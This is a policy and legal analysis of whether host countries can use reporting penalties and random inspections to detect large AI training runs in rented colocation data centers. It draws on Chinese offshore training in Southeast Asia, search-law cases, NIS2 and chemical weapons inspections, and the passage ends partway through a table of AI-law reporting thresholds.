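# Reporting Penalties and Random Inspections in Countries That Host Colocation Data Centers

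## Colocation data centers and the proposal

Reporting penalties and random inspections are two measures a government can use to learn whether companies are training large artificial intelligence (AI) models on its territory. A reporting penalty punishes a company for failing to declare such training, or for declaring it late or falsely. In a random inspection, officials visit a site chosen by lot, whether or not anyone suspects a violation there. Regulators in other industries have long used both. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, proposed them for countries where foreign AI companies might rent data centers. A host country is the country where the data center stands, whatever the nationality of the people who run or use it.

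### Training runs and their size

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers called weights. A training run is the continuous computation that sets them. The weights start at random values. The software then makes the model predict pieces of text, measures the errors, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them, and repeats this for weeks or months. Pretraining builds the model's basic abilities and takes a great deal of computing power, while post-training refines how it handles particular tasks. The owner then runs the finished model for customers, which is called inference. The same chips can do all of this work, so a hall full of AI chips does not by itself prove that anyone is training a model.

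The usual measure of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, each counted as one FLOP (floating-point operation). From the hardware side, the total is:

chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

*Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* (Financial Express) relays an outside estimate that two Chinese models of 2026, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each needed thousands of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's generation after Hopper, for two to three months. Suppose a training run used 5,000 chips for 75 days, or 6.48 million seconds. National Law Review (2026) lists one Blackwell chip, the B200, at 36,000 in the unit that American export rules use, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, that is 2,250 trillion operations per second. If the chips reach 40% of that speed,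 the run takes 5,000 × 2.25×10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 6.48×10⁶, or about 3×10²⁵ FLOP. The chip count and the 40% are illustrative assumptions.

A developer can also calculate the total from the model and its training text, since training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of that text. An outsider who can see only the machines has to use the hardware formula, which gives only an upper limit unless the outsider knows what share of peak speed the machines ran at.

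### Who sees what in a rented hall

A colocation data center rents space, power and cooling to several customers, who usually bring their own computers. Customers may rent anything from a few racks in a shared room to whole halls, which suits companies that need a data center but do not want to build one. Few data centers are large enough for AI work on this scale. Abungu and colleagues cite research from 2023 which found that only about 325 to 1,400 of the world's tens of thousands of data centers had the 10 megawatts or more that an AI supercomputer then required. That 10-megawatt threshold still fits the example above, since 5,000 Blackwell chips draw about 10 megawatts at roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, cooling included.

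Up to four parties stand between the building and the model.

| Party | What it supplies | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation operator | Building, power, cooling, network connection | Power use, floor space, entry logs | What the computers calculate and, often, for whom |
| Tenant | The hardware in the hall | Its own equipment and its contracts | What a customer does on machines that the customer controls |
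| Compute provider (often itself a tenant) | Computing time on its hardware | Billing details, number of chips and hours, basic data on hardware use | The customer's code and training data |
| Developer | Code, data and the plan for the model | The whole run, including any part at other sites | – |

One company can fill several of these roles. A developer that installs its own chips in a rented hall is the tenant, and there is no separate compute provider. A cloud company that owns both the building and the chips is both operator and compute provider, so it knows a good deal about how the chips are used. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that a compute provider can likely use billing records and basic hardware data to develop ways to distinguish training from inference and measure the computation used. They add that a provider cannot currently verify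 finer details, such as the kind of training data, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

In a colocation data center, the operator has the electricity meter and the tenant has the hardware data. The meter readings are at best weak evidence of training. A steady draw near the contracted maximum for two months is consistent with a training run, but an inference service with customers in many time zones can produce a similar pattern. If a developer splits a run between two providers, neither provider can calculate its total size. Only the developer knows for certain what it is training and how large the whole run is.

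Malaysia has a real chain of this kind. Megaspeed, a cloud company from Singapore, was at one point due to rent 68.4 megawatts there from the operator Bridge Data Centres, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Its Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, is a tenant in data centers in the country. Investigators suspect that Megaspeed helped Chinese customers obtain restricted chips, and the company denies illegally diverting any. An operator at the bottom of such a chain could lease out the power without learning which developer used it. The Straits Times reported in November 2026, in *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, that Malaysian regulations do not require data centers to disclose their end users. Nvidia requires some customer information from its cloud partners, so it may know more than the Malaysian government about who uses a data center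 there. It also caps the partners' Chinese business at 49% of the services they offer.

### The 2023 proposal

Abungu and colleagues argue that countries outside the United States, China and Europe, such as India and Singapore, could also matter for preventing an AI catastrophe, partly because developers might train powerful models there. For government-funded supercomputers, such as India's AIRAWAT, they suggest conditions of access, including detailed reports on large training runs and mandatory pauses when a model shows significant capabilities and misalignment (the pursuit of goals that do not match human values). They say private companies managing supercomputers should monitor and report large runs, and perhaps check who their customers are.

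The proposal for colocation data centers is more limited. The host government could set high penalties for reporting failures and conduct "random inspection tours" of the buildings. It could also officially adopt a policy of cooperating closely with any American or international body that enforces rules on large-scale training. The paper concedes that host countries can only play a supporting role, because the leading AI companies will probably keep their headquarters in the United States, which makes American regulation "probably the key way to keep them on a tight leash".

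That is the entire proposal, and it leaves most of the design open. Abungu and colleagues do not say who must report (developer, compute provider or operator), to which authority, or from what size of run. Nor do they specify the size of the penalty, the number of inspections or what inspectors should look for. They do not state the reporting duty that the penalty would enforce; the closest they come is their advice on privately managed supercomputers in the preceding paragraph. A footnote on penalties cites a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit on monitoring chips to verify compliance with training rules. The brevity is reasonable in a paper with a much wider subject. The idea also addressed a real gap. Heim and colleagues observed a few months later that neither the 2023 American executive order on AI nor the European Union's proposed AI Act had developed practical measures such as randomized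 spot checks.

For the two tools to work, six things have to be true:

1. Developers carry out large training runs in rented halls outside their home countries. If they do not, the host has nothing to inspect.
2. The host government has legal authority over those runs, even where the developer, the tenant and the owner of the chips are all foreign.
3. A law can describe the reporting duty so precisely that companies and officials recognize a failure when they see one.
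4. A penalty can cost a company more than it gains by staying silent.
5. Random inspections detect enough unreported runs that companies take the penalty seriously.
6. Host governments will adopt both tools and use them, including against customers they have spent years attracting.

A higher penalty can partly make up for a lower chance of detection, and vice versa, because a company that weighs the risk will consider both together. Nothing makes up for a lack of legal authority or political will. These factors hardly matter if developers keep their large runs in their home countries.

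### Do developers train in rented halls abroad?

In 2023 the record suggested that they did not. Abungu and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI appears to have trained GPT-3 in Ohio and GPT-4 in Iowa, and they read this as a preference for sites near a company's main offices. Iowa is half a continent away from OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, so the facts better fit a preference for sites in the same country. Their case was a forecast, for which they gave several reasons.

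The best of these arguments concerns latency, the delay in sending data over a distance. A chatbot constantly exchanges messages with its users, so it helps to have the servers nearby. A training run has no users to answer, so its chips can be far from the developer, though the enormous amounts of data they exchange with one another are a reason to keep them in one place. The argument has held up well, and it is useful to a host government because a run at a single site is easier to find than one spread over ten.

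Their argument about land and money is more mixed. Many of the countries in question have cheap land, good fiber-optic networks and governments eager to offer tax incentives. But the study of Google's data centers that Abungu and colleagues use to show what companies look for also lists cold areas, which most of Southeast Asia lacks. Their evidence that large enough buildings already existed comes mostly from Amazon and Microsoft facilities, and partly from the size of the solar farms that supply them. Most of these are the cloud companies' own data centers, so they are weak evidence about rented halls.

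The last reason was data-localization rules, which require companies to keep certain data inside a country. A developer that wanted to train on India's data might have to do so in India. So far, the clearest effect of such rules has been to keep a country's own companies working at home rather than to bring in foreign developers. ServerNews reports in *Alibaba и ByteDance натренировались тренировать передовые ИИ-модели в ЦОД Юго-Восточной Азии* that, because China bans sending personal data abroad, Chinese companies must do the work of adapting models for domestic customers inside China.

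US export controls brought training to Southeast Asia, a cause that the 2023 forecast did not include. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced Nvidia chips to China, but the rules appeared to let Chinese companies rent time on those chips in neighboring countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then came to rank among the leading importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review.

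In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their newest language models in Singapore, Malaysia and other nearby countries. Jacobs writes in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, a summary of the report, that the companies lease capacity from non-Chinese operators and that the shift had been steady since April 2025, when Washington tightened controls on a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Unnamed people with direct knowledge of the arrangements said that portions of the training for Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao models took place abroad. They said DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans and trained inside China.

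The most specific account of a single developer is about Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that Moonshot rents the computing power for its training and gives priority to overseas providers (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). The same person said that without overseas access, the usual six months between major releases could become twelve or more, and that capacity within China could not fill the gap. This account comes from one anonymous source, and a late release of the next Kimi model would not be enough to confirm it, because a second source in the story blames delays on American companies' efforts to stop rivals from training on their models' answers. Two outside analysts describe a similar pattern in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could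 delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The consultant Paul Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centers, while other Chinese developers combine Nvidia and domestic hardware. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that limits on remote access would affect large pretraining runs most.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, also found physical evidence of which chips were used to train models with published weights. When a training run begins, the chips generate random starting values in a pattern that depends on how many processing units each chip has. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132, and its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Traces of the pattern survive training. DePue tested the method on 24 models whose hardware was publicly known, and it was right every time. Six recent models from four Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, matched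 Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not export to China. Tom's Hardware, in *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, notes that the method does not reveal where the chips were. The companies may have rented them abroad or used smuggled ones at home. The Financial Times's sources described DeepSeek as training in China.

### How much of the capacity serves training

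Estimates of how much AI computing power Chinese companies rent abroad differ. ChinaTalk puts it at about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026, and at a third of what is suitable for training the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents (analysts use the H100, an Nvidia chip, as a unit of computing power). ChinaTalk describes these numbers as illustrative, and in April it estimated that more than a third of all China's AI computing power was rented abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects the share to be a quarter by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

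Most of this capacity seems to be in a few places. Of the overseas computing power that the research institute Epoch AI tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants, ChinaTalk finds about 94% at three data centers in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. DayOne operates two of them and Bridge operates the third. The count may miss smaller sites, but for a Malaysian official, most of the problem could be at a handful of sites.

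Malaysian officials will most often hear a broader figure, an estimate by people in the industry that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market, as The Straits Times reported. That would be 700 megawatts, or seventy times the 10 megawatts of the example run. But the estimate doesn't separate training from other uses, which are substantial. Alibaba and ByteDance also use Southeast Asian data centers to serve their customers outside China, ServerNews reports. DayOne earns 69% of its revenue from a single customer with a short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance, and a company like that needs a great many chips just to recommend videos.

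ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) estimates that China as a whole uses about 128,000 H100-equivalents for training and 431,000 for inference, which puts training at about 23% of the total. The same share of 700 megawatts would be about 160 megawatts, enough for sixteen runs of the example's size at once. The author admits to a good deal of guesswork, and the national ratio may not hold abroad. Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips for inference while most still prefer Nvidia's for training, which should raise the training share in overseas data centers, though ByteDance's video business lowers it. Still, only a very small training share would leave no room for a flagship model. Even a tenth of the 700 megawatts would be 70 megawatts, enough for seven such runs.

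It is less clear how much of the training takes place under colocation in the strict sense. Some Chinese developers rent computing time from a company that owns both the building and the chips, which is the arrangement Jacobs describes. ByteDance and Alibaba also asked the US government for permission to put 1.12 million Nvidia chips in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but it returned the applications without a decision. A reporting law that applied only to landlords who rent out space without chips would not cover either case.

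The countries that host training may also change. After a US licensing rule on overseas computing for Chinese companies took effect on November 19, 2026, Nvidia reportedly told server makers to stop shipping to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*). Moonshot has stepped up its search for capacity in Europe, according to The Business Times. The chips already in Johor remain there, and their operators can apply for licenses, so training in Malaysia won't necessarily end soon. But the next large training runs could well take place in countries not usually considered hosts today.

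The claim that developers train abroad in rented facilities therefore holds for several Chinese companies in 2025 and 2026, though the exact share is unknown. Abungu and colleagues had other companies in mind, which weakens their concession. The United States can order an American developer to report a training run wherever it takes place. It can restrict the chips that Moonshot and Alibaba rent, but it cannot easily make them report how they use those chips. Because the data center is on its territory, the host government may be in a better position to ask these developers for reports than it seemed in 2023.

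## Legal authority over a rented data hall

A host government can demand reports only from those subject to its law, and it can inspect only where its law lets officials enter. International law gives it a strong legal basis for both. National search law poses more difficulty, because it may treat the landlord's office, a tenant's locked space and a tenant's computers differently.

### Territory and nationality

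The territorial principle allows a state to regulate conduct that takes place on its soil or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle allows it to regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) points out that several governments can therefore claim authority over the same data center. Suppose a Chinese developer trained a model on chips held by Megaspeed's Malaysian arm. Malaysia could regulate the training run because the chips are there, Singapore could regulate the parent company, and China could regulate the developer. The United States would also claim authority based on the chips.

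All of these claims concern the power to make rules, which is separate from the power to enforce them on site. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. China could order the developer to report the run, and Singapore could order Megaspeed to produce its records, but neither could send inspectors to the hall without Malaysia's consent, while Malaysia could normally send its own without anyone's permission.

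A host country has trouble enforcing penalties against foreign developers. A developer in Beijing with no office, staff or property in Malaysia can ignore a Malaysian fine, but the tenant and the operator cannot, because their equipment and buildings are in the country. A reporting law therefore has to bind at least one party with assets in the host country, or make a foreign developer appoint a local representative before its run begins. A compute provider with chips in the hall is a natural party to bind. Heim and colleagues would give compute providers a role like that of airlines in aviation security, which keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding.

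### How often the operator is foreign

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often data centers stand outside their operator's home country. In mid-2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries, searched by hand where it found nothing clear, and reviewed every entry themselves. They identified 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. Few projects publish their number of chips, so the study uses investment as a rough substitute for computing capacity.

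| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including inside China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The paper puts the foreign-operated share at about 53% of investment. That figure is the sum of the American and Chinese rows, so it includes Chinese companies operating inside China as foreign. Counting only Chinese operators outside China, which account for 1%, lowers the foreign share to about 49%. A larger problem is that the operators of another 36% are unidentified, so the foreign share could be anywhere from 49%, if they are all domestic, to 85%, if they are all foreign.

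The study is also limited for colocation because it counts a company as an operator if it either runs the facility or provides cloud services there. This groups Equinix, which mainly rents out space, with Amazon's cloud business. An American cloud company renting a hall from a local landlord could appear as the operator even though the landlord runs the building. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the move of Chinese training to Southeast Asia accelerated.

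Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's computing capacity, made up of the 54% on its own soil and 48% of the 46% located elsewhere. They distinguish such a claim from actual control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. A host country keeps its territorial authority when the operator is foreign, but the company may receive conflicting orders, since the United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad.

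### Documents, buildings, cages and machines

An inspection of a colocation data center can involve four separate powers. Each tenant usually keeps its racks in a private hall or in a cage, which is a locked enclosure on the data center floor.

| Power | Who can consent | What officials need if that party refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | The company that keeps them: the operator for leases, entry logs and power bills, the tenant for hardware lists and customer contracts | A written demand under a statute, which the company can challenge |
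| Enter the building | The operator | A power of entry and, in some countries, a warrant |
| Enter a cage or private hall | The tenant | A power or warrant that covers the tenant's space |
| Examine the machines | The tenant for the hardware, and often its customer for the code, data and weights | A power or warrant that covers computer data and says what officials may read |

In *Stoner v. California* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a police search of a guest's room, even though the clerk could open the door, because the right to privacy in the room belonged to the guest. By the same reasoning, a colocation operator can hand over its own list of tenants, but keeping a spare key for fires and repairs does not entitle it to let inspectors into a tenant's cage.

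Officials who lawfully enter a data hall may still lack the authority to read data from its machines. The US Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* (2014) that police who seize a phone during an arrest generally need a warrant to search its contents. A phone reveals far more about a private life than a chip's usage log does, so the comparison is loose. Still, if a statute only allows officials to "enter and inspect premises", a tenant can plausibly argue that they may copy the serial numbers on its chips but may not log in to its servers.

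### Unannounced entry in the United States

American courts have examined random inspections in unusual detail. In September 1975, a federal workplace-safety inspector arrived at Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing company in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the company, but it had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner asked for a warrant and turned the inspector away when he had none. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the owner, holding that the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes.

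The decision nevertheless made warrants easy for inspectors to get. The agency did not need evidence of a violation. It only had to show that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. A judge could issue the warrant without notifying the owner, so the inspection could still be a surprise. Three justices dissented because they thought a warrant without suspicion made little constitutional sense, and they would have allowed routine inspections without a warrant. All eight justices who took part therefore accepted inspections without suspicion, but they disagreed about whether those inspections required a warrant.

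Drawing lots is about as neutral a way as a host government has to choose which sites to inspect, provided that someone can prove how the draw took place. The agency in *Barlow's* had obtained a court order to inspect the company, but its application neither described the inspection program nor explained why the company fell within it. An authority that keeps no record of its draw would have similar difficulty showing why it selected a particular site.

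American law also has an exception for "closely regulated" businesses, and the U.S. Supreme Court, in *New York v. Burger* (1987), explained how it works. Five police officers visited a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and asked for its license and its record of vehicles. The owner had neither. The officers copied identification numbers from cars and parts, checked them against a police computer and found stolen property. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for such inspections:

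- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to the scheme.
- The statute must do the work of a warrant, by telling owners that inspections will happen and by limiting their time, place and scope.

The method would work easily in a data hall, where officials could compare the serial numbers on chips with import records or a list of missing hardware. It is less certain that data centers would qualify for the exception. A long history of regulation helps, but the Court noted that if history were decisive, a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify. New York's junkyards already needed a license, had to keep records and faced criminal penalties. A country that licensed large AI data centers in a similar way would have a better argument than one that added an inspection clause to its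 general business law. The exception is not secure even within the United States, because New York's highest court rejected it under the state's own constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992).

The most important case for the penalty is *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015), which concerned hotel registers. Los Angeles required hotels to record guests' details, keep the records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. A hotelier who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because police could arrest an owner on the spot, before any neutral person had reviewed their demand. The duty to keep records remained in force.

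The city argued that hotels were closely regulated, but the Court replied that it had recognized only four such industries in 45 years. The Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015) quotes the majority as saying that hotels do not pose a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Little's *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* reads the decision as narrowing the earlier exception. That makes it harder to rely on *Burger* for data centers, though a government could argue that the most powerful AI models do pose such a risk.

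Justice Scalia's dissent defended random checks. He argued that the register deters criminals only if hotels keep it, and that police find out whether they do through spot checks, which involve little more than reading a book at the front desk. The majority answered that review need not be slow or common. Officers could issue a subpoena, a simple written demand that requires no suspicion. They could guard the register if they reasonably suspected that the owner would alter it while a judge considered an objection. They could also get a warrant in advance without telling the hotel.

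A host government would repeat the city's mistake if it fined a tenant millions for turning inspectors away without first giving the tenant a chance to seek review. But a data hall is harder to guard than a book, because a developer can delete logs from another country while an official stands at the cage door. The equivalent safeguard would be an order to preserve the logs and send copies to someone outside the developer's control. A two-day dispute is less than 3% of the 75-day example run, so a developer could pause the run to destroy evidence with little delay.

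### Europe, Malaysia and India

In Europe's leading case, *Société Colas Est and Others v. France*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2002 that the right to respect for the home, in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, extends to company offices. French inspectors investigating collusion over public contracts had visited several offices of road-building companies at the same time, under a 1945 ordinance that did not require a judge's authorization. According to the judgment, they also took documents about contracts outside the list under investigation. The Court found that the visits and seizures violated Article 8. Its main objection was that the officials alone had decided on the number, length and scale of the searches.

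The Court does not always require a warrant. In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), which concerned an inspection by competition officials, it accepted that effective court review afterwards could make up for the lack of a warrant, but found that the company had not had such a review. It was stricter in *Halabi v. France* (2019), where planning officials had entered residential premises without the occupier's consent or a judge's authorization. Offices have weaker protection than homes, so the Court would probably treat a data hall more like the premises in the competition cases.

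Malaysia's constitution has no clause on unreasonable searches. It protects liberty and property, and the Federal Court said in 2010 that personal liberty includes a right to privacy, but a company would have weaker constitutional protection there than in the United States. The restrictions on random inspection are in ordinary statutes. Under the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which covers licensed cloud providers, the regulator can demand information that it reasonably believes is relevant to its work. To search premises, officials normally need a magistrate's warrant based on reasonable cause to believe that someone has committed or is committing an offense. Once they have a warrant, the Act gives them access to computer data, including passwords and decryption codes.

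These powers over machines are strong, but officials can use them only on suspicion, and choosing a hall at random gives a magistrate no reason to suspect anyone. Malaysia's Occupational Safety and Health Act 1994 offers another model. It lets officers enter a workplace at any reasonable time for the Act's purposes. Parliament could write a similar power for data halls, combine it with the access to computer data in the 1998 Act, and limit what inspectors may read.

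Indian courts would look more closely at such a law. In *District Registrar and Collector v. Canara Bank* (2004), India's Supreme Court struck down a provision of Andhra Pradesh's stamp-duty law that let anyone authorized by the Collector, a local official, enter premises and inspect documents there, including a bank's customer records. The judges objected to the lack of safeguards and to the Collector's freedom to choose whom to send. The decision drew on American search cases, so an Indian inspection law would be safer if it met the standard of *Barlow's*.

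### Drafting the inspection power

A law that could survive a challenge in the stricter of these courts would need roughly the following provisions.

1. **Sites.** It defines the data halls it covers, for example by electrical capacity, and tells operators and tenants that inspectors may arrive unannounced.
2. **Selection.** Officials draw sites by a written procedure and keep a record of each draw, so that a judge can check that nobody picked a target.
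3. **Warrants.** A judge can issue a warrant without notice on the strength of that record, and officials do not have to show suspicion.
4. **Scope.** The law separately authorizes inspectors to demand documents, enter the building, enter cages and examine machines. For the machines, it lists the data they may read.
5. **Refusal.** A company can get a quick decision from a neutral official before any penalty for refusal applies. Meanwhile it must preserve its logs, and officials may seal the cage.
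6. **Review.** A court can examine the inspection afterwards, and an inspector who discloses trade secrets commits an offense.

Not every host country's constitution requires all six. The written record of the draw is worth keeping in any case, since it takes almost no effort and also guards against corruption. A judge's approval takes more time, so a country without a warrant requirement could reasonably focus on review afterwards.

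### Random checks under the EU's NIS2 Directive

The European Union's NIS2 Directive, a 2022 cybersecurity law, comes close to this model as written. It covers data center providers. For those it classes as "essential", mainly the larger ones, national authorities may carry out on-site inspections and off-site supervision, both of which include random checks. They may also order security audits and demand data and documents. Medium-sized providers usually count as "important", and authorities supervise them only after seeing signs of a violation.

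The country where a data hall is located may not be the one that supervises the company running it. EU countries generally supervise companies established on their territory, but the Directive assigns data center and cloud providers to the country of their main establishment in the Union, which is usually where they make most of their decisions about cybersecurity risk. If a colocation company manages its security from Amsterdam and rents out a hall in Finland, the Dutch authority supervises the company. The Finnish authority can inspect the hall if the Dutch authority asks for assistance, but only within the limits of that request.

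Supervision by the country of the head office saves a company from answering to 27 supervisors, and it suits cybersecurity, where one head office often sets the rules for every site. It suits AI training runs much less well. If a company based in Amsterdam leases out a hall in Finland, the chips and the electricity meter are in Finland, and staff in Amsterdam may know only that a tenant has leased the hall. Finland would also need a different legal basis to look for unreported AI training, because NIS2 is about protecting networks and gives authorities no general mandate to do so.

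The Directive's rule for providers from outside the Union is more useful to a host. A provider without an establishment in the EU must appoint a representative in one of the EU countries where it offers services. If it doesn't, any of those countries may take legal action against it. A host outside Europe could apply the same idea to foreign developers, but it should base supervision on the location of the hall to avoid the Finnish problem.

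NIS2 also leaves a gap in coverage. According to the Directive's preamble, "data centre service" does not include a data center that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. NIS2 covers a colocation operator and a cloud company that rents the hall, but a developer that installs its own chips in a rented cage and uses them only for its own model is neither.

### How chemical plants admit international inspectors

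Abungu and colleagues want host countries to cooperate with American or international enforcement bodies, which raises the question of whether foreign inspectors could enter a private data hall. Chemical companies have faced similar inspections since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. The treaty bans chemical weapons and covers civilian factories that make or use certain chemicals. It binds states, so each member has to pass a law that binds its companies.

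Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a factory declares its activities to a national authority, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. For some types of plant, the OPCW chooses which sites to inspect partly at random. It then notifies the government, whose officials escort the inspectors to the site. The treaty requires 48 hours' notice for plants handling the more sensitive industrial chemicals and 120 hours for the rest, so inspections are announced even when sites are chosen at random. That much notice may be acceptable for a factory with tanks and pipes, but a data center tenant could change a great deal in a hall full of computers in five days.

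The United States built the principle of *Barlow's* into its 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. The government first asks the owner for consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason. If the owner refuses, the government applies for an administrative warrant, which a judge issues if a sworn statement shows that the plant is subject to routine inspection and that its selection followed the treaty. A challenge inspection, which one member state requests because it suspects another of a violation, requires a criminal warrant based on probable cause. Under Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996, a minister authorizes inspections, and obstructing inspectors without a reasonable excuse is an offense. Singapore and India passed implementing laws in 2000 and Malaysia did so in 2005, so all three have already accepted international inspectors in private factories.

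The treaty protects trade secrets in several ways. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. In a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether a listed substance is present. In the United States, a company can also sue the federal government for losses if international inspectors reveal its secrets.

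Most of these protections would work in a data hall, but logging off the computers would hide what the inspectors came to see. The restriction on chemical analysis is a better model. Inspectors could be allowed to establish how many chips a tenant used, for how long, and whether the total passed the reporting threshold, without reading the tenant's code or copying its weights. A data hall would still be more complicated than most factories, because it may contain the secrets of an operator, several tenants and their customers, while the company that runs a chemical plant normally owns the secrets inside it.

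### A hall where the host has given up jurisdiction

A data embassy is a space in a foreign data center that the host agrees to treat somewhat like an embassy. Estonia keeps backups of important government records in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter the space without Estonia's consent. Because the space stores only these records, keeping officials out does little to weaken AI oversight. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published for consultation a draft Global AI Hub Law that would go much further. It proposed data centers for foreign governments, and also commercial ones where foreign law would apply to customers' data.

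If a developer trained a model in a hall on Estonia's terms, the host could not inspect the hall, however good its domestic statute. The 2023 proposal's second condition, legal authority over the run, would not be met. A host can prevent this when it negotiates the agreement. It can limit the space to government storage, cap its electricity supply, or require the foreign government to report and inspect large training runs. Depending on the agreement, the host may also keep authority over the building around the protected space. It could then read the electricity meter and find out that a supposed archive was drawing 10 megawatts.

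### A hall with another government's workloads

A foreign government may also rent ordinary commercial space, with no special agreement. State immunity then protects it mainly against lawsuits and the seizure of property that it uses for public purposes, and protects it less when it acts commercially. An inspection that only counts chips is neither a lawsuit nor a seizure, so immunity does not clearly prevent it. Examining the data is riskier, because diplomatic archives are inviolable wherever they are, and an embassy could argue that its files on a rented server are part of them.

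A search authorized under the host country's law can still lead to an international dispute. In December 2013, Australian intelligence officers with a warrant from the attorney-general took documents and data from the private Canberra office of a lawyer who represented Timor-Leste. In March 2014, the International Court of Justice nevertheless ordered Australia to keep the material sealed and not to use it against Timor-Leste. Australia later returned it, and the case ended without a final judgment. The claim to confidentiality was unusually strong because the documents concerned a legal dispute between the two countries, but seizing ordinary government data could provoke a similar case.

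Inspecting cage by cage avoids most of the conflict. The foreign government could certify which cages hold its official work, and inspectors could examine the others as usual. A government might help a private company by certifying the company's training run as its own. The host could make this harder by requiring the certificate to state the number of chips and the power they need, and by counting the chips without looking at any data. If a certificate listed 5,000 of the latest Blackwell chips, the host would have reason to ask the foreign government for an explanation.

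### A tenant with a contract or an investment treaty

The weaker of the two objections is that an operator may have signed a confidentiality contract promising its tenant never to reveal what is in a cage. A private promise does not normally override a statutory duty, and many such contracts allow disclosures that the law requires. The host country can remove any remaining doubt by stating in the statute that a company does not breach its contract by giving information to inspectors.

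An investment treaty binds the government itself. A Chinese company with data center equipment in Malaysia might bring a claim under the investment agreement that China and the Southeast Asian countries signed in 2009, arguing that inspectors treated it unfairly or that a leak of its trade secrets amounted to expropriation. Such a claim would probably not keep inspectors out, since tribunals mostly award compensation afterward. But the prospect of a large award can deter a government from inspecting at all.

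Past arbitration awards suggest that a general inspection law would hold up well against investors' claims. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a tribunal held that a non-discriminatory regulation for a public purpose, adopted with due process, is not normally an expropriation. In 2016 another tribunal rejected Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay's cigarette-packaging rules and ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs. However, tribunals do not have to follow earlier awards, and *Methanex* made an exception for cases where the government had given the investor specific commitments. Countries competing for data centers often make such commitments in incentive agreements. Before passing an inspection law, a host should check whether any of these agreements promised a tenant stable rules or freedom from inspection. The host should also select sites for inspection from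 all large halls, whatever the tenant's nationality, because a law aimed only at Chinese tenants would be much harder to defend against a claim of discrimination.

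## What counts as a failure to report

A host government with authority over a data hall can demand reports, but it can fairly punish a missing one only if the law makes clear who had to file it and when. A reporting duty has five parts: who reports, what triggers the report, when it is due, what it contains, and which later changes require an update. A gap in any part gives a company a defense. If a law requires notice "before training" without defining training, a developer can describe the first month of a run as an experiment and argue that no notice was due.

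### Reporting under the AI laws of late 2026

Four AI laws use the amount of training computation to decide which developers have special duties. None of them requires anything from the company that rents out the data hall or the chips.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | What the developer must send or publish | Notice of a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it | Only if the developer knows before training ends |
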